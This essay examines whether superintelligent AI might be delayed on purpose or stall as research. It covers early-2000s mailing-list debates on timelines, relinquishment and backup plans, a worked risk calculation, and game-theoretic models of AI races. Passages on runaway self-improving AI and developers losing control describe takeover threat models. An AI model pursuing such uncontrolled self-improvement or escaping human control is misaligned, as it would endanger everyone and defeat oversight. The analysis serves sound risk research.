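# Delaying superintelligent AI, and telling a stalled research programme from a dead end

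## Two reasons superintelligence might not arrive on time

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for expecting it within the first third of the twenty-first century. It might not arrive by then because people hold the work back, or because the work continues but doesn't succeed. The first possibility raises the political question of whether a society can choose to wait and keep to that choice. The second raises the question of how researchers and funders can recognise a failing approach early enough to move money and people to something else.

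In 2002 only the second reason looked pressing. In an August 2000 postscript to his paper, Bostrom found supercomputers slightly ahead of schedule and software progress hard to measure. In another, from October 2005, he saw no dramatic recent breakthrough in general AI. People on futurist mailing lists argued in 2001 and 2002 over timelines and backup plans, but few thought anyone needed to arrange a delay for a technology that hardly seemed to be advancing. Bostrom thought strong political opposition might form once human-level machines were at issue. Until then, he expected commercial and military interest to easily overpower any resistance.

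By late 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as a year before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws to slow the most advanced work, although he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker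 Nvidia had disagreed with Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Superintelligence had still not arrived. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that even the two companies' unreleased models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

### Terms

Writers around the year 2000 used *strong AI* for a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Most people now call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A machine that could keep a shop's accounts one month and learn to teach chemistry the next, as well as a capable person could, would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it plays.

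*Superintelligence* is a higher standard. By Bostrom's definition, it has to be far more intelligent than the ablest people at almost everything, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creative scientific work among the fields it must master. One system would have to beat the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. Bostrom left open how anyone would build it, but he excluded companies and the scientific community because they perform much worse than one human brain in many fields, even though they can do things that no single person can. For example, he pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

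The other terms describe the years in which neither has arrived, and a gardener with a poor bed of tomatoes can illustrate them. She thinks the soil is at fault, so each spring she changes the fertiliser and weighs the crop. Her belief and method make up a small *research programme*, a line of work in which people share core assumptions and a way of extending them. If she has seedlings ready but keeps them indoors until the frost has passed, this is a *delay*, a deliberate slowing or halting of work that she is able to continue. If she spends as much time and money as ever for five summers and the crop barely improves, her programme is in a *stall*, though the next fertiliser may still work. If a wall keeps the sun off the bed, no fertiliser will work and the programme is a *dead end*, an approach that cannot reach its goal however long she pursues it. She cannot tell a stall from a dead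 end by the weight of the crop alone. If she plants a few pots on a sunny balcony while she still has hopes for the bed, they are a *backup plan*, a second route to the goal or a protection against failure that people fund before they have given up the main route.

### Compute, training and Moore's law

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run.

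The language models behind chatbots consist of very large sets of adjustable numbers, and *training* is the process of adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. Developers repeat this step over enormous collections of text, and each repetition requires computation, so training a larger model or using more text takes more chips or more time. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks by trial and error and receives rewards for passing tests.

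*Moore's law* describes how fast chips improve. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Bostrom preferred to restate the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because engineers may find ways to increase that ratio other than shrinking transistors.

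Computing power grows about a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every eighteen months, and about a thousandfold if it doubles every twelve. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, and Bostrom's lower estimate for matching a human brain was 100 trillion. Closing that gap takes about six doublings, or six years at the faster rate and nine at the slower. He expected a machine of that power between 2004 and 2008.

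Moore's law is a trend, not a law of physics. Chip manufacturers rely on it when they decide what to develop next, and they need customers to pay for the result. Bostrom put spending on microchip research in the late 1990s at $20 to $30 billion a year and warned that progress could slow once that funding levelled out. Hardware therefore improves partly because people have a use for it, so chip sales help AI research advance and also give some indication of how well it is going.

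### Three explanations and what an observer would see

If superintelligence has not arrived by 2040, it may be because people chose to wait, or because the approach researchers followed has stalled or reached a dead end. It may also be that no approach can achieve it.

Vernor Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) describes how a failure to reach the Singularity, the point at which technology creates minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect, would look from the outside. Vinge still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future, so he offered a scenario rather than a forecast. In it, large software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failure and their sponsors withdraw. Customers then lose interest in advanced chips that nobody can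 use properly. Manufacturers slow their improvement schedules, and Moore's law fails even though there may be no physical barrier in sight. Materials research eventually stagnates too, partly because it depended on new generations of computers. Improvements in simple, regular hardware such as data storage are the last to stop.

Vinge attributed all this to people never finding out how to "do the software". That could mean that they followed the wrong approach or that no right one exists, and the symptoms he described fit both explanations. To tell which is right, an observer needs to compare several approaches. If methods that share few assumptions each improve quickly and then stop at about the same place, the observer has more reason to suspect that the goal is impossible than that the methods are wrong, though only a proof of impossibility would confirm it.

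A deliberate delay should leave different evidence, because the people involved could continue but have chosen not to. Developers would cancel work before it failed, and buyers would want more computing power than the rules allowed.

| Sign | People chose to wait | The approach is stuck | The goal is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Funds remain available and move to safety, security or permitted work | Funds stay high while results flatten, then leave | Funds move from one approach to the next, and each flattens in turn |
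| Published work | Pledges and rules appear; papers on the restricted work thin out | Papers continue, with small gains on old problems | Early gains in each approach end short of the goal |
| Hardware sales | Demand presses against a limit | Demand falls because buyers cannot exploit new chips | Sales depend on other uses of computers |
| Failed projects | Few, since developers stop before the attempt | Large, well-funded projects collapse | Failures recur across unrelated approaches |

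No single row is enough to tell the two explanations apart. Chip sales, for instance, could fall because a government limits training or because nobody knows what to do with the chips. Buyers who can't get enough chips would suggest the first explanation, and idle machines would suggest the second.

An observer would also have to check that the programme had kept its resources. AI nearly stopped progressing in the 1970s and 1980s, and Bostrom, drawing on the roboticist Hans Moravec, attributed this to stagnant computing power. AI researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. A dollar bought more computing each year, but budgets fell just as fast, so the power of an advanced AI system stayed near one million instructions a second, which Moravec put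 at the level of an insect's brain. Bostrom concluded that AI was harder than some pioneers had thought, but that the episode was no evidence that it would remain unfeasible forever.

Strictly speaking, those decades were only partly a stall, since the field had lost much of what it needed to work with. Bostrom's diagnosis of insufficient hardware can explain why the early attempts failed, but it does not follow that the same researchers would have succeeded with better machines.

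### When a delay looks like a stall

All these signs depend on outsiders being able to see the work, and in 2026 they mostly could not. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that observers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on the market. The commentator thezvi observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration appeared once METR included the internal models.

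Those companies were holding back releases while research continued. A secret halt to the research itself would be even harder to recognise. If a government or company stopped its largest training runs without announcing it, but kept its staff and budget, outsiders would see steady spending and few new results, just as they would if the research had stalled.

A partial delay causes a milder form of the same confusion. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company's other work can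 continue meanwhile. An outsider who had not read the announcement would see a fully funded laboratory that had become a little slower.

A company whose next model had disappointed could also announce a safety delay, and the gap in its calendar would look the same as a deliberate one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the real one. METR's inspection makes a hidden stall less likely in this case, since its researchers saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. But readers cannot check that finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

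More disclosure would help outsiders interpret an apparent stall. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' scores over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If the scores covered unreleased models, outsiders could distinguish a laboratory that withholds its progress from one that makes none. To determine whether a lack of improvement was due to choice or failure, they would also need to know which training runs the laboratory had attempted.

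### Why the two questions belong together

Whether superintelligence is delayed on purpose or research stalls, people have to decide what to do with the extra years. Those who delay have usually named a purpose. Anthropic wanted its delay of six weeks or more mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human intentions. Nobody chooses a stall, and funders must then decide whether to keep funding the same programme or back another. Vinge noted that the prospect of the Singularity makes long-term planning almost impractical, but that without it, plans reaching more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. He recommended research into longer lives and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

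Both questions also depend on how much AI can improve through hardware alone. If progress requires almost nothing but more computing power, a government can slow AI by controlling chips, and years of failure on weak machines are little evidence against an approach. If new ideas matter more, researchers can make progress despite a limit on chips, and an approach's failure on ample hardware is a reason to doubt it.

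The early evidence counted against the simplest version of the hardware view but did not refute the view itself. In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 260 trillion operations a second, well past Bostrom's lower estimate for the brain, yet in March 2008 he still saw no major breakthrough in general AI. But he had warned that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines that matched the best supercomputers, and his upper estimate for the brain was almost 400 times Blue Gene/L's speed. A 2026 METR study examined the role of compute in a case where progress sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and that they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI itself. This finding concerns only the speed-up,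 so growing compute may still explain much of Anthropic's earlier pace.

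## How the debates of 2000 to 2007 set timelines against backup plans

Much of the early argument over when superintelligence would arrive took place on the Extropians list, an email list for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Members predicted different dates, and their predictions affected which precautions they thought were worthwhile, since a protective measure that takes thirty years is of little use to someone who expects superintelligence within ten.

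### Forecasts and deadlines

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed building a *seed AI*, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, then use its added intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky announced the plan on the list in January 2000, six months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where he later worked. He aimed to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

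He chose these dates because he wanted AI to arrive before *nanotechnology*, not because he thought they were the most likely. To him and his readers, nanotechnology meant molecular machines that could build almost anything, including weapons and copies of themselves. He expected powerful organisations to race to build such machines and then use them against each other, and he saw a significant chance that nobody would survive. He thought a superhuman AI could prevent this catastrophe if it came first.

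To judge how urgent this was, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if research continued at its current pace without help from the others. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020 and *uploading*, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, at 2040. For nanotechnology he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, as predicting it for 2015, and he moved the date earlier as he read of breakthroughs and new investment. On these figures AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought a determined project could close that gap, because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, but that uploading was too far behind. He had a small budget in mind, about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for three years.

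A few months earlier, in *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) had imagined an uneventful wait until July 2007, when the Institute would borrow the world's spare computing power for a day to test an AI. He dropped this idea from the plan, largely because he feared that a program running across the internet would attract protests and regulation.

By October 2001 Yudkowsky was giving probabilities. Eugen Leitl, who often posted to the list, had joked that anyone who forecast the Singularity for 2040 or 2050 could avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, agreed with him and put a 90% probability on the Singularity arriving between 2005 and 2020. He extended the range to 2025 in case nobody organised an effort to bring it about. He thought a nuclear war could still prevent it, as could a "Butlerian Jihad", the crusade against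 thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, but ordinary regulation could not. He considered 2050 too improbable to be worth planning for. He later recalled that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until an earlier or later date no longer seemed very likely.

Other people gave wider ranges or none. The novelist Vernor Vinge had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity Your Future as a Black Hole* describes a 2004 talk in which the novelist Bruce Sterling said that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. He thought the Singularity now felt like a dot-com bubble idea with no business model. In August 2002, list member Brian Atkins argued that people would have to face superintelligence eventually, even if other dangers came first.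 In *Re: Nightline comments on AI*, Anders Sandberg (2002) replied that he had no confidence that it was "a simple and necessary step".

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, made the most direct challenge to the short timelines. In June 2002, while Yudkowsky and Leitl were arguing about whether anyone should be allowed to build a seed AI, Finney (2002) pointed out in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that both assumed AI would make significant progress fairly soon. He saw little evidence that the field was on a successful path, and cited Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer common-sense knowledge, which he described as "massively failing". As far as he knew, no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. Finney expected nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement to cause severe problems long before AI did.

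Yudkowsky had read the same history differently. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that only Douglas Lenat had ever tried to design an actual mind. Lenat's program Eurisko had discovered useful strategies in areas from games to chip design, and since it "did pretty well", Yudkowsky saw no long history of failure to explain. However, Lenat also founded Cyc, which was Finney's example of failure. The two men disagreed about which past projects counted as attempts. Yudkowsky excluded most of them because they had modelled only single facets of thought on very weak computers. But if a forecaster can decide afterwards that a failed project was not a real attempt, no number of failures will count against the forecast.

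### Whether to slow the work down

In April 2000 Wired (2000) published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Until the year before, Joy had expected improvements in chips to reach physical limits around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that chips could keep improving for another thirty years, and that by 2030 people would have machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough computing power for an intelligent robot, and that a robot species able to copy itself would be only a small step further.

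Joy had the same worry about genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three could produce things that replicate, and misusing them would require knowledge rather than a rare material such as uranium. He considered two ways of living with the danger and rejected both. Emigration into space would leave most people behind, and those who left might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that it might attack living things. That left *relinquishment*, his term for restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous.

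Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that giving up the new technologies would be harder. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in national laboratories, and radioactivity helped inspectors to monitor them, whereas private companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers. Inspectors would need access to commercial secrets on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues. Joy called verification difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem. The next month the Extropians' website published a reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which dismissed his ideas about relinquishment as unrealistic.

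Leitl thought Joy was right about the danger but wanted a more limited response. In *Re: Revolting AI* (Leitl, March 2002), he wrote that he did not oppose AI as such and considered it inevitable in the long run. He objected to anyone building a self-improving AI during what he called a window of vulnerability, while people still had slow biological bodies and depended on a single planet's ecosystem. During that period, he argued, a runaway machine could kill everyone, perhaps only as a side effect of its growth.

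In June Leitl recommended that, while the window lasted, people reduce the rate of the most dangerous experiments and advance technologies that made them less vulnerable. He considered research on machines at the level of insects and small mammals fairly safe, and would have discouraged only groups working toward human-level general intelligence. Other list members objected that somebody would build such a machine anyway. Leitl replied that they were assuming that success during the window was certain and that nobody could intervene. He expected the work to require so much that a project was unlikely to succeed while staying secret.

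Another member, Michael Roy Ames (2002), replied the next day that nobody could curtail such experiments, because people could easily run them on millions of computers around the world. He added that people gain safety through power, and that more power would now require more intelligence. If well-meaning groups held back, he argued, malicious ones would take the lead. He equated relinquishment with suicide and said he would not stop trying.

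Leitl and Ames disagreed about how much equipment a dangerous AI would need. Neither gave a figure, and neither could have established one in 2002. Leitl's proposal had a chance if the first human-level machine required a facility on the scale of a shipyard, which a government could find and inspect. If an ordinary computer was enough, Ames was right, because a government can't search every place that might hold one.

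Yudkowsky objected to slowing research because of who would obey. He predicted that an attempt would affect non-profit and university groups before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. The remaining researchers would be the ones he least wanted to succeed. He gave no example, and the order would depend on the method. A condition attached to research grants would reach universities first, while a shortage of a necessary component would affect everyone who needed it.

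Yudkowsky's own plan was some evidence that enforcement would be hard. He had advised his supporters to keep copies of their work in several countries and to be ready to move to Australia or China if American law became too inconvenient. He also advised them to prepare to work anonymously in case of a complete ban. He thought such a ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and he hoped that visible preparations to leave might deter legislators.

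Leitl called enforcement a separate issue that people would address "in due time". He thought that the public tolerated AI research only because it did not yet believe in the risks, and that once this changed, those who had started early might influence the policy. Yudkowsky replied that enforcement was the crux and repeatedly asked for a concrete scenario, which Leitl said he did not have.

### The arithmetic of relinquishment

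Leitl and Yudkowsky had argued about Joy's proposal a year earlier. Leitl had written that Joy was right and that people should "hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001) replied on 30 April, in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, that nobody could entirely eliminate *existential risks*, Bostrom's term for dangers that threaten humanity as a whole, so people should try to make the total risk as small as possible. Using illustrative figures, he accused Joy of preferring a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk to a guaranteed 20 per cent risk.

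The 1 per cent is the chance that relinquishment works. In the other 99 cases out of 100 it fails, and Yudkowsky supposed that it would then have made matters worse, for example because rogue groups had developed AI or nanotechnology in secret. The total risk of relinquishment is therefore

0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

which is almost three times the 20 per cent risk of going ahead openly. On these figures relinquishment is clearly a mistake.

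But the result changes if relinquishment has a better chance of working. If *p* is that chance, the total risk is (1 − *p*) × 60 per cent. At a chance of one half, the risk is 30 per cent, still worse than going ahead. At two-thirds, it equals the 20 per cent risk of going ahead, and above two-thirds relinquishment is safer. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the 1 per cent figure, which he did not derive from anything.

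It also depends on his assumption that a failed attempt triples the risk. In general, relinquishment is safer when its chance of success exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the risk of going ahead to the risk after a failed attempt. If a failed attempt left the risk at 20 per cent, any chance of success would justify trying. If going ahead carried a risk of 40 per cent instead of 20, relinquishment would need to succeed only a third of the time. Leitl thought a working seed AI would very probably destroy humanity. Someone who puts that risk at 90 per cent should prefer even a hopeless attempt at relinquishment, because the risk after it failed would be only 60 per cent.

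A different correction favours Yudkowsky. He assumed that successful relinquishment carried no risk, but Leitl was asking for a delay, after which somebody would still build the machine. If a successful delay lowered the eventual risk only to 10 per cent, an attempt at delay would need a four-in-five chance of success to match the overall risk of 20 per cent, and a higher chance if the delay lowered the risk by less.

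Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to emotion, arguing that Joy regarded a 60 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk as identical disasters because he could not tolerate any existential risk. Joy's essay does not support this. He proposed reducing the world's nuclear weapons to 100, which he thought would remove the threat of extinction, so he was willing to live with some danger. He also believed that inspectors could verify relinquishment, so he would not have put its chance of success at 1 per cent. The two men could have disagreed about the probabilities rather than about how to weigh them.

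### The backup plans

The people in these debates wanted backup plans for two different outcomes. AI might fail to deliver the benefits they were counting on, or it might work and harm people. Few of them said which outcome they had in mind, and some of their plans would help with only one.

Yudkowsky's earliest backup was *intelligence enhancement*, the raising of human intelligence by biological or technical means. In late 1998 he described a seed AI as the quick way to win. If it proved impossible, he would turn to increasingly sophisticated forms of enhancement, from software that pools many people's judgements to brain surgery. Other members of the list wanted the same technology in case AI succeeded and proved dangerous. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Re: AI Researchers: Are They Evil?*, quoted one who hoped, along with several others, to become superhuman before superintelligent machines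 could destroy them. Enhancement would help this group only if they achieved it before anyone built such machines.

In December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement and offered to share his ideas with them. He wanted at least $100 million a year for such a programme, a thousand times the sum with which he had once hoped to begin building an AI, and a way around the legal problems with the FDA, the American drug regulator. He concluded that humanity was not attentive enough to support the work, while Moore's law kept making AI easier. A reader who quoted the passage years later, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), asked whether he had written it before or after he realised, in late 2002, that a safe AI was harder and more dangerous to build than he had thought. The passage doesn't make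 this clear. An enhancement programme could have insured against both a failure to build AI and a careless success, because cleverer people might succeed where others had failed and might also build AI more carefully. It could also have brought a dangerous AI closer.

Leitl preferred uploading, which he wanted mainly as insurance in case AI was built and turned out badly. An uploaded person would think at machine speed and need no air or crops. Leitl expected that such people could eventually confront a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players". According to Yudkowsky, Leitl had once suggested that a few people should upload themselves first, without increasing their own intelligence. They would scan several million others, store them, disperse them across the solar system and only then lift the restrictions. Leitl later said this was just a sample scenario.

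The difficulty was that uploading might not arrive before superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky had already called uploading "post-Singularity technology" in *Intelligence enhancement* in November 2001. In June 2002 he asked how a world could have enough computing power to upload millions of people without anyone having used some of it to build an AI in a basement. Bradbury thought the order depended on which hardware came first. If chemists produced molecular computers before anyone could build machines that assemble things atom by atom, people could upload themselves before a superintelligence existed. If the assemblers came first, they could produce enough hardware for a superintelligence within weeks or months. Leitl admitted that uploading would come first only if people advanced it while also preventing the construction of a seed AI, so his backup plan could not protect anyone if that delay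 failed.

The protective measures that Leitl mentioned in March 2002 had a similar purpose. Some would enhance people, and others, which he called offensive, would deal with the ways a dangerous AI might emerge. He offered to supply a list but did not include one. These measures were meant to protect against AI that was built and did harm, although a population that depended less on one planet's ecosystem would also be safer from other disasters if AI never came.

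*The Plan to Singularity* contained backup plans for a different problem, that AI might arrive after nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted engineers to design survival stations in space in advance, so that some people could escape a war between nanotechnological powers. He also wanted programmers to design a "brute-force" seed AI that they could run as soon as nanotechnology produced much faster computers. He compared it to Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. By his estimate, Deep Blue won by examining two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. He hoped that enough computing power could likewise make up for a crude program's lack of intelligence. He also proposed storing knowledge of AI in Australia, which might survive a nuclear war.

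After the Singularity Institute began work, he kept the original plan as a backup. It had called for a whole industry of programmers sharing their code, but he now believed a small private team could build a seed AI. If the problem proved too hard for such a team, he would return to the larger effort. This again insured against AI failing, but only if the cause was a lack of programmers. If his basic ideas about intelligence were wrong, an industry that followed them would fail too.

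Vinge's 2007 talk is the clearest example of planning for a world in which AI fails altogether. He had based several scenarios on the future of Moore's law in a 2005 talk, but this time he started from software. He called the early years of this future the "Age of Failed Dreams", and expected projects to collapse, demand for chips to shrink, and large automated systems to cause disasters. He noted that human air traffic controllers occasionally send two aircraft into each other, but an error in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point. People would have excellent entertainment and huge databases, but would lack the software to exploit the databases. They would also lack nanotechnological assemblers, which probably needed something like AI to succeed.

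In such a world, no superintelligence would protect people from nuclear war or environmental collapse. Vinge sketched a "Golden Age" of gradual improvement, but he feared that repeated catastrophes and recoveries were much more plausible. He proposed research into longer lives because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about what happens then. They would also remember earlier mistakes. He compared them to the elders of the earliest human tribes, perhaps 35 to 65 years old, whose experience gave their groups an advantage. He stressed that he meant old people with young bodies, who do not yet exist.

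Vinge's other proposal was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. One civilisation can't safely experiment with its own survival, but dozens of separate ones could learn from each other's histories by radio, and no single disaster would kill everyone. Launching a kilogram into low orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000, and Vinge opposed any large programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut this cost at least tenfold. He suggested prizes, and promises by governments or large companies to buy launches from anyone who reached a given price. He conceded that cheap access to space would be close to a weapon of mass destruction, but he accepted the short-term risk, which he hoped was small.

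Both proposals were insurance against the dangers that would remain if AI failed. Vinge said that settlements would probably matter after a Singularity too, but he did not offer them as a way to escape one. Joy's objection applies here, since a hostile superintelligence could presumably follow people to the asteroids. Longer lives would give no protection against it.

### How the forecasts turned out

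Yudkowsky's target dates of 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI, and nobody tested one on the world's spare computers in July 2007. The ranges he gave in October 2001 ended in 2020 and 2025, which have also passed. He was plainly overconfident in insisting that later dates were hardly worth considering, but one failure does not show that his method was bad, since even forecasters who are right nine times in ten sometimes miss. Vinge's window and Joy's date for an intelligent robot both run to 2030, so they remain open.

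The nanotechnology forecast did more damage to his argument. Nobody has built the general-purpose assemblers that he expected around 2010, and fear of them was his main reason for hurrying. He had written that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020 to create a seed AI, and he had longer than that. Secret nanotechnology was also one of the dangers behind the 60 per cent in his 2001 illustration, so for those decades, at least, he probably overestimated the harm of a failed attempt to wait. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review, lists his prediction of near-term extinction from nanotechnology among its clearest examples of a mistake. Its author deliberately selected poor predictions and acknowledged that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a full survey. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and he later supported a halt to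 the work he had wanted to speed up.

Finney was right that AI was not close in 2002, but nanotechnology and brain enhancement have not become serious problems first, as he expected they would. Leitl correctly predicted that people outside the field would start taking the risks of AI seriously, although it took about twenty years. His guess that a dangerous AI would need more than an ordinary computer looks better than Ames's claim, since the most advanced systems of 2026 come from companies with very large numbers of specialised chips.

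The short timelines also gave people a reason not to start slow backup plans. A human enhancement programme that began in December 2002 would by now have run for 24 years and cost $2.4 billion, on Yudkowsky's minimum figure. It might have produced nothing, but it would have had more time than his forecasts allowed. In 2001 he had given planning for 2040 as an example of what people do when they are afraid of embarrassment. In 2026 AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended 2040 as a target. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

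## Whether a society can hold back a technology it is able to build

Delaying superintelligence until 2040 would require companies and governments that could build it to hold back, even though it might make its owner richer and more powerful than any rival. Many people who have thought about superintelligence doubt that anyone would show such restraint, mostly because of competition. Game theorists have modelled this argument, and the history of other dangerous technologies offers some cases to check it against.

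### The argument from competition

Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and competitors would favour the more able one.

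This argument assumes that someone else is always able and free to build the machine. That would be true if only one country banned it, but not if an agreement bound everyone with the necessary equipment.

In April 2004, J. Andrew Rogers described a dilemma for AI developers on SL4, an email list about the Singularity. He wrote that an AI is worth nothing until its owner uses it, and is worth more the stronger it is. But he considered AI cheap to build and relatively easy to steal, so the more an owner uses it, the more likely it is to meet competition from other people's AIs. A developer who keeps a system secret and limited will soon fall behind a more aggressive one, who stays ahead by strengthening a system as fast as possible but quickly reaches the point where nobody can control it. Rogers expected both developers to lose control, with almost the same average outcome.

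If he was right, the fast developer gains very little by hurrying. Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, later used a similar point against racing in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023). Grace argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, but the winner of a race to superintelligence may be the AI itself. Rogers's dilemma also depends on AI being cheap, which Leitl and Ames had disagreed about.

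### The race as a game

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can win by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which ranges from 0 (a rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

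Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. In return it accepts an extra risk of disaster of *ε*/*n*. The teams have no further reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

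*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this fraction is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
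| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

This race is more dangerous when more teams take part, and safer when the teams are less hostile to one another or the technology rewards skill more than risk-taking. It is also more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

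In this model somebody always builds the machine, and the teams choose only how carefully to build it. Modelling whether they would build it at all takes a different game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the view they oppose as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Two states each receive 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and receive 2 instead of 3.

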